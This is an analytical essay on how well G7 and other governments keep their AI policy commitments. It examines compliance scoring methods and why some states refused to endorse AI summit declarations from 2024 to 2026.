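The closest thing to a systematic measure of whether governments keep their promises on AI comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of students, scholars and professionals based at the University of Toronto. After each summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, the researchers select about 20 of the leaders' commitments and look for public evidence of what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers then convert the average score to a percentage, so that +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

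| Commitment | Average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: ensure AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunity at work | 94% | 100% |
| 2025: sustain programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% | 50% |
| 2025: adopt AI to help build secure energy systems | 88% | 100% |
| All 20 commitments scored for 2025 | 80% | 73% |

The 2025 figures come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), and the 2024 figure comes from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025). Kirton, who works with the same group, found average compliance of 92% for four earlier AI commitments, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. He concludes that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

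That is too generous, because the 92% average covers only four of the 57 commitments that G7 leaders had made on AI by 2024. A fifth commitment scored at 50% would have cut it to about 84%. The 22 scored commitments on digital matters average only 74%, according to *G7 France*. Kirton's paper was also written for a discussion that Amazon Web Services helped to organise, where a finding that governments keep their AI commitments was probably welcome.

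The group does not score the year before a promise, so its figures cannot show whether members did more because they had promised. To earn full marks on inclusion at work in 2024, a government needed four "strong actions", which could include funding research on how AI will change work or teaching children about AI. Large governments do such things every year. If each member would have taken eight such actions anyway, all of them would score 100% even though the promise had changed nothing.

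The scores also don't reflect reversals very well. The period for that commitment ran from June 2024 to May 2025, which included Trump's first months back in office. Under the rules, cancelling relevant programmes can count as acting against the commitment. The United States received full marks even though the new administration had revoked Biden's AI order, which dealt with workers' rights, and was closing diversity programmes across the government.

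The group is not always lenient, however. It gave the United States −1 on both peace in the Middle East and pressure on Russia, and the lowest-scoring commitment of 2025 averaged 31%. That commitment, to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with a set of minimum criteria, was one of the few that named a specific new product. By contrast, members scored 100% for promoting investment in quantum technology, a promise that is hard to break. The scores may therefore reflect how easy a promise was to keep at least as much as how seriously governments took it.

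The promises on AI have also become more appealing, as a smaller share of them deal with risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit dealt with risks, compared with eight of 47 in the 2025 leaders' statement on AI. High marks for helping small firms adopt AI are weak evidence that the same governments would keep a promise to restrain it.

### Stronger words or a new government?

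Some governments endorsed one text and refused the next in the same series. If moral language predicted continued support, these governments should have used weaker moral language beforehand than those that kept endorsing.

The United States did not. Its officials took a stronger moral line on national security in the Council of Europe talks than the Europeans did, and it wrote the Political Declaration itself. Britain's case is less clear. It objected in Paris that the text neglected security, which had been a main theme at Bletchley, so its refusal to sign was at least compatible with its earlier words. China's summit language in 2023 was the same as everyone else's because all the signatories had agreed a single text. Joint declarations generally hide any differences in conviction among the states that sign them.

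A change of government looks like a better explanation at first.

| Refusal | Had the government changed since the last signature? |
|---|---|
| China, AI summit in Seoul, 2024 | No |
| China, military summit in Seoul, 2024 | No |
| United States, AI summit in Paris, 2025 | Yes |
| Britain, AI summit in Paris, 2025 | Yes, but to a party that had promised stricter rules |
| United States, military summit in A Coruña, 2026 | Yes |

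A change of government accounts for both American refusals, but it explains nothing about China, and in Britain it would suggest the opposite outcome. Nor does it explain why the United States and Britain signed in New Delhi under the same leaders who had refused in Paris. Looking only at refusals would also exaggerate its importance, because Germany and South Korea both changed government in 2025 and still endorsed the text from A Coruña.

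The Republican platform of 2024 was a better guide to American conduct than anything American diplomats had signed. In it, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Such pledges can also fail, as Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules did. Trump's own record is mixed. He was president in 2018, when the G7 adopted its 24 commitments on AI, eight of them promoting gender equality. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration criticized "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas".

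The same plan offered to work with like-minded nations in line with "shared values", so the US kept its moral language after changing its policy, as Finland and Lithuania did when they left the landmine ban. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was sceptical of international governing bodies but said the administration was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not decided what to do. The US signature on the Council of Europe convention also still stands, so a later president could seek to ratify the treaty without renegotiating it.
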